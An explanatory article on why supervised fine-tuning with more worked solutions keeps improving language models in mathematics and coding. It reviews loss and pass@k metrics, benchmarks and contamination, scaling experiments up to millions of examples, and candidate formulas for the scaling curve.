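# Why more supervised fine-tuning data keeps improving language models at mathematics and coding

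## Supervised fine-tuning, its data, and how results are scored

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with the responses they want it to give. In mathematics and programming, those responses are worked solutions. Models usually solve more problems as the number of solutions in the training set grows, and in some experiments this improvement continues up to about a million solutions. Researchers still disagree about why.

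### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is first pretrained to predict each next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, including mathematics, but has had no particular training in answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on different text, still by predicting the next token. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, for example, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on school mathematics with the same objective used in pretraining.

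Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define the SFT loss as an average over the training set. For a set of N examples it comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\ y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th prompt, y<sub>i</sub> is its response of T<sub>i</sub> tokens, and P is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the response's t-th token given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over each response's tokens and averaged over the data set.

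One example comes from GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released. In the version that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, the prompt is a question about how many clips Natalia sold in all if she sold them to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The response has two lines of arithmetic, 48/2 = 24 for May and 48 + 24 = 72 for both months, followed by the answer, 72. Suppose the model gives the token "24" a probability of 0.5 where it belongs in the response. That token then adds −ln 0.5, about 0.69, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the token adds about 0.05.

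The sum of these terms is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole response, so the loss is lowest when the model would reproduce the given solution word for word. The formula does not measure correctness, and giving probability to a different but equally valid solution does not lower the loss. This is one reason researchers judge the finished model by its answers and not by its loss.

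Including the intermediate steps in training solutions matters a good deal. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, without a chain of thought (the written steps before the answer), its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported more mixed results on harder problems. Training on full solutions raised accuracy by a relative 10%, but the models of the time did worse when they wrote out steps before answering than when they answered immediately. Later work favors including the steps. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which models fine-tuned without them did substantially worse.

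### Where the worked solutions come from

People wrote the early training sets. Contractors wrote about 7,500 training problems and solutions for GSM8K, and Hendrycks and colleagues gathered another 7,500 problems with full solutions from high-school competitions. This work is slow, mainly because new questions are hard to write. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that a well-educated student can solve hundreds of word problems in a day but will struggle to invent varied and instructive new ones.

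Most of the larger sets therefore come from other models. The model that writes the solutions is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. For instance, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and their solutions for *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*.

Teacher models make mistakes, so experimenters usually use rejection sampling, in which they sample many solutions to a question with a known answer and discard those that reach a different answer. In the notation of *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), sampling M responses to each of N questions gives N × M candidates, and M<sub>i</sub> of the M responses to question i are kept. The teacher seldom answers hard questions correctly, so solutions to easy questions make up a larger share of the filtered set unless the experimenter corrects for this.

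The teacher model does not have to be stronger than the student. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on GSM8K, then used the fine-tuned model to sample 100 solutions to each training question. They dropped every solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then added these solutions to the original training set and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set. This raised the GSM8K test score of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, from 35.9% to 41.7%.

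Teacher models today have often already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the standard method as running such a model on questions with checkable answers and keeping the reasoning that agrees with the known solutions. For code, tests can take the place of a known answer. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and these pass the check too.

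### What "more data" can mean

Researchers can enlarge a training set by adding questions or by adding solutions to existing questions. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) drew 1,000, 10,000 and then 100,000 questions from one collection, and its student models kept improving on science and general reasoning tests as the set grew. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), whose model handles images as well as text, increased the number of verified solutions per question from one to eight, and the average score across its benchmarks rose from 50.5 to 55.2.

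Yuan and colleagues expected doubling the number of solutions to help less than doubling the number of questions, because it adds no new problems. Sampling more solutions also soon produces repeats. Their fine-tuned LLaMA-7B produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per training question, of which only 5.25 were distinct. Accuracy was about the same whether or not they kept the repeats, so it is more useful to count unique examples, meaning different prompt-response pairs.

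Both kinds of growth also lengthen the training run unless the experimenter prevents it. In each update, the training software uses a batch of examples to compute a small adjustment to the model's parameters. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A run's update budget is its total number of updates, which equals the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used three epochs and batches of 16. The following example starts with those settings and a small imaginary training set.

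| Training run | Questions | Unique examples | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 188 |
| Twice the questions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 375 |
| Two solutions to each question | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 375 |
| Twice the epochs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 375 |
| Twice the questions, half the epochs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 188 |

Dong and colleagues trained for three epochs at every dataset size, which is like comparing the top two rows. If the score goes up, the cause may be the new questions, the extra 187 updates, or both. The bottom row keeps the number of updates fixed, but the model makes fewer passes over each example.

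### Pass@1 and pass@k

The basic score is pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled answer solves. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the score from one round of answers is noisy, and researchers commonly average over many rounds. Li and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem and reported the share that were right, which measures much the same thing with less variance.

Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of computing it. They drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that were correct, and averaged over problems:

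$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked from the n without replacement, are all wrong. Putting the measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is more obvious but gives a biased estimate. Their Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

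The gap can be much wider than that. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 independent attempts at a problem all fail is 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 0.076, so its pass@256 is about 92%. A model that always solves the same 1% of problems and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is still 1%. A high pass@k at large k means that right answers turn up somewhere among the model's attempts, but a user who asks only once may not get one. The metric also counts a lucky guess the same as a sound derivation.

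The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 100 epochs. Accuracy with one guess rose almost throughout, even though the loss on the test problems soon began to rise too. The share of problems solved within 100 guesses peaked in the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. They attribute this drop to repetition, which they say made the model overconfident, so that its guesses covered fewer of the possible solutions.

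### The benchmarks

Research on this subject often uses three mathematics tests. GSM8K has a little over 1,000 test problems, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 5,000 test problems from high-school competitions, and a script compares the model's final answer with the reference answer. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-question exam for strong school students, so each question is worth almost seven percentage points.

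HumanEval, by Chen and colleagues, is the oldest of the common coding tests. It has 164 hand-written tasks, each requiring the model to complete a Python function that passes a few unit tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the programming contests of LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code and succeeds if the edited code passes the project's own tests. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

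LiveCodeBench dates its problems because of contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in training data. Jain and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model scored much lower on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, which suggests that it had trained on the older ones. They also found a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, that did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. A curve of HumanEval scores against fine-tuning data may therefore overstate how much a model has improved at coding.

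SWE-bench has had the same trouble. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers select 500 sound problems, called SWE-bench Verified, and by early 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for no longer reporting scores on it. Of the 138 problems that OpenAI's reviewers audited, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

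### The puzzle

The question dates from 2023, when *LIMA* reported good conversational results from only 1,000 curated examples. Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and general conversation datasets, increasing the portion of each from 1/256 to the whole. They concluded that mathematics and code improve consistently with more data, while general ability levels off after roughly a thousand examples.

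Their curves are less regular than that summary suggests. General ability kept rising slowly past a thousand samples. Code scores varied irregularly for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and only the largest model gained a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data. Mathematics showed the clearest trend, with scores rising at every model size.

In March 2024 Li and colleagues, whose own training sets had up to 960,000 examples, listed these findings together in their related-work section and added that "the intrinsic reasons behind this scaling effect have not been thoroughly investigated". Many studies have investigated them since, without reaching agreement. In their survey, Yu and colleagues list studies in which fewer than 1,000 careful examples were enough to bring out strong reasoning, and others in which long training proved essential. They warn that many of the conclusions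 are correlational, since a set with longer solutions, for example, may also differ in difficulty, structure and the teacher that wrote it. The main proposed explanations are that more data makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, that it covers more of the skills the problems require, that it brings more optimisation, and that the gains come from better examples rather than more of them.

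## What experiments found as the training set grew

Since 2023, researchers have measured how test scores change as the fine-tuning set grows, using sets that range from under a hundred examples to 2.5 million. Scores usually rise, at a rate that depends on the model, the test and the kind of data added, but in a few experiments extra data lowered them.

### School mathematics

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned seven LLaMA models on random portions of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, from 1/32 (about 230 problems) up to the whole set. From an eighth of the data upward, each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the test score, a pattern called log-linear growth. The gains still varied, with LLaMA-7B going from 17.9% to 22.7%, 30.9% and 35.9% over those three doublings. With less data the results were erratic. After three epochs on 1/32 of the data, LLaMA-13B solved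 none of the test problems.

They also reported that better models gain less from each doubling. LLaMA-2 70B, the strongest of the seven, went from 57.8% to 63.2% over the same three doublings. Their explanation is that a better model has already learned more of the reasoning in pretraining, so it learns less from the solutions. For such a model, fine-tuning on a small training set can even be worse than no fine-tuning. LLaMA-65B scored 50.9% without fine-tuning when its prompt included eight worked examples, and it had to be fine-tuned on about half the training set to beat that.

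This second finding depends on how long the small training runs lasted. For each portion of the data, Yuan and colleagues tried three epochs and a longer run with as many updates as the run on the full data set. They reported whichever scored better on the test problems. Their appendix gives both results, so one can calculate the gain per doubling in two ways.

| Model | 1/8 of data, 3 epochs | 1/8 of data, 24 epochs | All data, 3 epochs | Points per doubling, better small run | Points per doubling, equal updates |
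|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16.5 | 17.9 | 35.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 21.8 | 20.8 | 41.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 19.5 | 18.4 | 43.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 33.4 | 28.5 | 50.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 39.3 | 31.6 | 54.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.0 | 35.8 | 59.3 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 57.8 | 38.9 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 8.1 |

When training runs use the same number of updates, the largest models gain at least as much from each doubling of the data as the smallest. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of extra data, because training on the same 934 problems 24 times badly hurt the large models. The better run on the small training set is closer to what a developer would get, and measured against that run, stronger models mostly gain less. However, the 1.8-point and 8.1-point figures both come from LLaMA-2 70B on the same problems.

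Yuan and colleagues then enlarged the set without adding questions. They pooled correct solutions from four of their fine-tuned models to make about 104,000 examples, which raised LLaMA-7B from 35.9% to 49.3%. The gain was about 3.5 points per doubling, compared with 6.0 when each doubling added new questions, though growth might have slowed at this size anyway. When the solutions came from a single model, accuracy levelled off sooner. LLaMA-7B scored 41.6% with 12 sampled solutions per question and 41.7% with 100.

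The pooled set did little for large models. LLaMA-33B gained 1.9 points, while LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-2 70B lost 0.3 and 0.9. Sampling error on a test of this size is about 1.3 points, so the losses may be due to chance. The 65B and 70B models both gained slightly from a pool of 110,000 examples that also included solutions from LLaMA-33B.

### Code and conversation

Dong and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, used the 110,000-example pool as their mathematics data. For code they used Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming exercises, and for general ability they used ShareGPT, about 86,000 conversations between people and chatbots. They started with 430 mathematics solutions, 78 coding exercises and 336 conversations, and quadrupled these amounts at each step.

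In mathematics, almost all the examples added in the last fourfold increase were additional solutions to questions already in the smaller portion, so the end of that curve mainly measures the value of extra solutions.

In the abstract published at the ACL conference in August 2024, Dong and colleagues wrote that general abilities "plateau after roughly a thousand samples", but in the preprint's abstract they wrote that general ability improves with about a thousand samples and then "improves slowly". The preprint's nearly monotonic curve supports the second wording, with most of the gain coming between 336 and 1,344 conversations. The difference matters because other researchers cite this result as evidence that conversation needs far less data than mathematics.

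Both abstracts also state that coding improves consistently with more data, but the body of the preprint supports this only for the 33-billion-parameter model. When trained on all the data, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 17.1% on HumanEval, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's 18.4%. The difference is about two problems, so some of the irregularity in the smaller models' curves could be noise. Dong and colleagues suggest instead that Code Alpaca's exercises are unlike HumanEval's and that only the largest model could generalise from one to the other. They also tested LLaMA-7B on MBPP, a set of about 1,000 simple Python problems, where its scores rose with the amount of code data. The irregular curve on HumanEval may therefore be due as much to the benchmark as to coding itself.

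### Competition mathematics, to 2.5 million examples

Synthetic data soon let researchers extend the curves to much larger training sets. In *Skywork-Math*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 2.5 million problems and solutions, starting from the MATH training problems and several other collections. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter base models on increasing amounts of this data. With all 2.5 million examples, LLaMA-2 7B, which was weak at mathematics before fine-tuning, reached 47.7% on MATH. Mistral-7B, which started out better, reached 51.2%, and DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, which had already had extra pretraining on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, reached 49.9%.

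MATH has five difficulty levels, and the growth looks quite different across them. The training set for the last column below includes 400,000 extra problems that Zeng and colleagues generated with GPT-4 from the harder part of MATH.

| Model and MATH level | 7,500 examples | 2.1 million | 2.1 million + 400,000 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, Level 1 | 17.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Level 3 | 4.8 | 48.2 | 52.9 |
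| LLaMA-2 7B, Level 5 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Level 1 | 38.0 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Level 3 | 15.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Level 5 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, Level 1 | 64.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, Level 3 | 37.8 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, Level 5 | 10.7 | 21.8 | 21.3 |

The large initial gaps between the three models narrowed as the training set grew. On Level 3 problems, DeepSeekMath's lead over LLaMA-2 shrank from 33 points to 10, and then to 6. Zeng and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning data can make up for a lack of specialised pretraining. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that weaker models have more to gain.

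Zeng and colleagues describe the growth as "far from being saturated", yet they added the hard problems because the curve had begun to flatten during the first 2.1 million examples. The final rise is not a continuation of that curve, because the new problems were harder and the models trained on them in a separate second stage. The harder problems helped mainly at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 5, only Mistral improved, and the other two models fell by less than a point.

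Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the easier problems were still needed by training on the hard set plus just 7,500 ordinary examples. Every model did worse at every level than it had with the full set. They take this as evidence that models should learn easy problems before hard ones, but the smaller mixture had about a sixth as many examples, so the result could equally reflect the amount of data.

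The models improved even though GPT-4 itself scored only about 50% on MATH and Zeng and colleagues estimate that around half of their solutions may contain errors. The runs on larger training sets also had more updates, which may have contributed to the gains. Every run lasted three epochs with batches of 32, so the smallest had about 700 updates and the run on 2.1 million examples had about 197,000.

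### Long chains of thought

Teacher models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, made training solutions longer. One solution can run to thousands of tokens, including checks and abandoned attempts, so the student model has far more text to learn from in each example than in a GSM8K solution.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, built a set of 1.2 million such examples called OpenThoughts3. It has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science, with solutions generated by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each question, so the set covers only about 75,000 questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on portions of the set of different sizes, the smallest with about 300 examples.

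| Test | Before fine-tuning | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |

The first 100,000 examples brought nearly all of the improvement on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Most of the improvement on LiveCodeBench came afterward. Measuring only MATH500 would therefore make data beyond 100,000 examples look almost useless, even though the model was still learning to solve many more programming problems. Part of the reason may be that only about 21,000 of the first 100,000 examples were code, if they had the same proportions as the full set.

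The same 100,000 examples also improved a model outside the Qwen family, raising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH500 and from about 13% to 44.4% on LiveCodeBench. The gains did not extend to every subject. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many academic fields, the Qwen model scored 12.7% before fine-tuning and 10.2% after training on all 1.2 million examples.

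Guha and colleagues report dips and jumps in their curves. They retrained and retested models on unchanged data and found that random variation did not fully explain this unevenness. Changes in the training settings may have contributed. The batch size rose in steps, from 32 for sets of under 1,000 examples to 128 for sets of about 3,000 to 31,600. Larger runs used batches of 512 and twice the 31,600-example run's learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Because of the larger batches, the run on 100,000 examples had fewer updates (at most about 980) than the run on 31,600 (about 1,230). Guha and colleagues tuned the settings for each scale, which is sensible for getting the best model from each data set, but it means that neighboring points on the curve differ in more than their data.

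The OpenThoughts results also show why it is risky to infer the effect of dataset size by comparing models from different projects, or even from successive releases of one project. An earlier OpenThoughts set had about a million examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 38.7% on AIME 2025. OpenThoughts3 is only a fifth larger, but it uses different questions and a different teacher, and the model trained on it scored 53.3%.

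### Programming contests and software projects

Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning-II*, looked for the point at which more code data stops helping. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write 1.4 million Python solutions to about 34,000 contest problems, an average of 41 per problem. They then trained 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct models on amounts ranging from 25,000 solutions to the full set. Only the 7-billion-parameter model improved substantially on LiveCodeBench as the data grew.

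Ahmad and colleagues plot this experiment's results without listing the scores, but they give numbers for a similar comparison. They trained their previous models on 737,000 Python examples, and the new ones on the 1.4 million Python solutions, another 1.1 million in C++, and a set of critiques that teach the model to judge its own answers.

| Model size | Python, earlier data | Python, new data | C++, earlier data | C++, new data |
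|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.3 | 55.2 | 4.3 | 51.9 |
| 14 billion | 59.4 | 59.4 | 17.2 | 55.3 |
| 32 billion | 61.7 | 62.1 | 28.3 | 58.1 |

The largest model gained 0.4 points in Python and almost 30 in C++, so it could still learn from fine-tuning but had stopped benefiting from more solutions of a kind it had already seen in great numbers. Part of the C++ gain may come from learning to answer in C++ when asked. In Python, the model was also already close to its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 65.6% on the same problems.

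Ahmad and colleagues suspect that more solutions to existing types of problem would improve the 32-billion-parameter model only a little more. They leave open whether raising the scores again would take new and more complex problems or orders of magnitude more solutions.

For software agents, each training example records a whole working session, in which a model reads a project's files, edits them and runs tests. In *SWE-Master* (2026), fine-tuning on such sessions raised the share of software issues resolved from 6.2% to 57.8%, but the gains flattened beyond about 48,000 examples.

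### When more data lowered scores

Some of the extra data in these studies made models worse. Yuan and colleagues tried to make new questions out of a model's mistakes. In one case, a fine-tuned LLaMA model misread an increase of 150% as 15%, and its solution would have been right if the question had said 15%. They therefore trained a model to write a question that fits a given solution, and used it to turn the fine-tuned model's solutions into new training examples. LLaMA-7B did worse on GSM8K when trained on the original and generated data together than when trained on the original data alone. They found calculation errors in some of the generated examples, and some of the new questions still did not match their solutions.

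Skywork-Math contrasts with this result, even though half of its data may be faulty too. The two experiments differ in scale, in the strength of the model that generated the data and probably in the kind of error, so they do not settle how much faulty data a training set can contain before it harms the trained model.

Adding correct solutions to a training set can also lower accuracy, depending on what the set already contains. *MetaMath* (2023) introduced MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 examples made largely by rewriting the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. Adding rejection-sampled solutions to MetaMathQA lowered accuracy, whereas adding the same kind of solution to the plain GSM8K training set had raised the scores of Yuan and colleagues' smaller models.

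Adding data from other subjects can also lower a model's scores. When Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-33B on all of their mathematics, code and conversation data at once, it scored 18.9% on HumanEval, compared with 26.8% after training on the code alone. LLaMA-7B fell from 18.4% to 14.6%, while LLaMA-13B rose from 17.1% to 19.5%. Mathematics scores fell by between 0.5 and 1.6 points. Mixing generally helped when they used only 1/256 of each data set. They argue that other subjects' data is useful when a model has few relevant examples and acts as noise when it has plenty. Removing conversations about code and mathematics from ShareGPT reduced the interference, which suggests that some of it comes from data that resembles the target subject but differs in style.

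### What is regular and what is not

The studies used different tests and starting points, so their scores are not directly comparable. The average number of points gained per doubling of the training set is a rough common measure.

| Model | Growth in training data | Test | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 934 to 7,473 GSM8K questions | GSM8K | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 934 to 7,473 GSM8K questions | GSM8K | 1.8 |
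| LLaMA-7B | 7,473 to 104,000 solutions, same questions | GSM8K | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7,500 to 2.1 million Skywork-Math examples | MATH, Level 3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 7,500 to 2.1 million Skywork-Math examples | MATH, Level 3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100,000 to 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples | LiveCodeBench | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100,000 to 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples | AIME 2024 | 4.1 |
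| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100,000 to 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples | MATH500 | 0.3 |

The most consistent pattern is that models with low starting scores gain the most, and it held even as the models, the teachers and the length of the solutions changed. The starting score seems to matter more than the number of parameters. DeepSeekMath gained less than half as much per doubling of the data as LLaMA-2 7B, a model of the same size. In Dong and colleagues' code experiment, the model that improved most steadily was a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, while a Qwen model of about the same size gained almost nothing in Python from Ahmad and colleagues' extra data. The LLaMA model was still solving only about a quarter of the problems on a fairly easy test, whereas the Qwen model was solving three-fifths of those on a hard one.

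Adding new questions also tends to help more than adding solutions to old ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because no experiment here compared the two from the same starting point with everything else equal. OpenThoughts3 is a partial exception, since its model kept improving on a set with 16 solutions to every question.

The rate of improvement and the training set size at which it stops vary between experiments. Solutions sampled from LLaMA-7B itself stopped helping it at about 22,000 examples, software agents leveled off after about 48,000, and Skywork-Math's models were still improving, though more slowly, somewhere below 2.1 million. Improvement also varies by test within a single training run. The Qwen model had almost finished improving on MATH500 when its LiveCodeBench score still had 20 points to rise.

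## The shape of the curve, and what a fitted formula can show

Researchers often fit a formula to scores measured at several training-set sizes. The formula can help a developer estimate how more data would change the score, and some researchers also treat its form as a clue to how fine-tuning works. Several formulas are in use, and those that agree closely on small training sets can give very different predictions for large ones.

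### Formulas for accuracy

The simplest is log-linear growth. If P is accuracy and D is the number of training examples,

$$P(D) = a + s\log_2 D$$

where s is the number of points gained with each doubling of the data and a sets the height of the line. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead fitted accuracy as a power of the data size:

$$P(D) = cD^{1/b}$$

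The constants b and c differ for each model and task, and every doubling multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2<sup>1/b</sup>. One can also apply a power law to the error rate, so that each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining errors:

$$1 - P(D) = kD^{-\gamma}$$

Li and colleagues published scores that can be used to test these formulas. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on synthetic problems, with a separate training set for each benchmark and three epochs at every dataset size.

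| Training examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 940 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,880 | 31.9 | 4.9 |
| 3,750 | 42.2 | 6.0 |
| 7,500 | 49.5 | 7.9 |
| 480,000 | – | 40.6 |
| 960,000 | 82.6 | – |

Suppose a researcher had only the first four rows. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 23.6 points over three doublings, or about 7.9 points each. Getting from 7,500 to 960,000 examples takes seven more doublings, so log-linear growth would bring accuracy to about 105%, which is impossible. On MATH, the gain was 1.3 points per doubling, so six more doublings would bring accuracy to 16%, but the real score was 40.6%.

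The error-rate formula does much better on GSM8K. The error rate fell from 74.1% to 50.5%, or about 12% per doubling, and seven more doublings at that rate would reduce it to 21%, which is 79% accuracy. But on MATH, the error rate fell by only 1.4% per doubling, and the formula predicts 15% accuracy.

The next table adds Raghavendra and colleagues' formula and one from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* found that in pretraining, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of the computation used. The table replaces computation with the number of fine-tuning examples. Each curve passes through the scores at 940 and 7,500 examples.

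| Formula | GSM8K at 960,000 | MATH at 480,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear accuracy | 105 | 16 |
| Accuracy as a power of data size | 224 | 32 |
| Error rate as a power of data size | 79 | 15 |
| Negative log of accuracy as a power of data size | 86 | 21 |
| Measured score | 82.6 | 40.6 |

Two of the formulas predict the GSM8K score to within four points, but all four predict too low a score on MATH. Raghavendra and colleagues' formula comes closest on MATH but gives an absurd prediction on GSM8K. They had fitted it to training sets of at most about 15,000 examples, where its lack of an upper limit causes less error.

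### Why one formula fails on one of the tests

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any rising curve has to flatten eventually. Accuracy on GSM8K was already 49.5% with 7,500 examples, and growth then slowed from 7.9 points per doubling to an average of 4.7. In the error-rate formula, gains per doubling are largest at the start and shrink from then on, so the formula cannot reproduce the MATH curve, where growth sped up from 1.3 points per doubling to an average of 5.5.

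Scores on the two benchmarks may be at different stages of the same kind of curve, one that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. MATH is much harder for LLaMA-2 7B, so its first four scores would come from the slow early part. Beyond 7,500 examples, the two benchmarks improved at similar rates. Li and colleagues noticed the acceleration and described the growth in accuracy as "almost in linear or even super-linear" when the data grows exponentially.

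Krajewski and colleagues saw the same S-shape on some benchmarks in pretraining, so they rejected a plain power law for accuracy. They point out that a benchmark's curve is the sum of the curves of its individual problems, so its shape depends on which problems it contains. For example, Skywork-Math's models showed very different curves on easy and hard problems, and a single MATH score averages over them.

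Loss and accuracy also scale differently. The probability of a whole response is e<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the loss summed over its tokens. If a problem has only one acceptable solution, and the summed loss on it starts at 4 and halves at each step to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the probability of producing that solution rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. A steady proportional fall in loss therefore gives a small gain in accuracy, then two large ones, then a smaller one. Real problems have many acceptable solutions, so accuracy depends less directly on the loss for any one of them, but a smooth power law in loss still does not imply a power law in accuracy.

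### Formulas that include pretraining

Most of the research on fine-tuning formulas concerns loss. It also has to account for what the model has already learned from pretraining.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this head start in units of data. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on English text first and then on Python. The "effective data transferred", D<sub>T</sub>, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the loss of a pretrained model of the same size. They found

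$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where D<sub>F</sub> is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those used to encode words and positions. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In their example, a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python had a head start worth about 1,000 times that much Python. The fitted formula gives roughly 475 times for the same case, so even a curve that looks close on a logarithmic chart can be off by a factor of two.

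Because α is well below 1, the head start grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning set. Ten times as much Python raises D<sub>T</sub> by only about half, so pretraining contributes a smaller share of the total. The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plentiful Python, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues used ordinary code files and warn that the result might not carry over to supervised training.

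Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, put the head start directly into a formula for the loss:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss on test examples, and D is again the number of training examples. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, B scales the part of the loss that more data can remove, and β sets how quickly more data removes it. D<sub>l</sub>, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model has already learned in pretraining. It is not a number of examples, because it is added to D<sup>β</sup> rather than to D.

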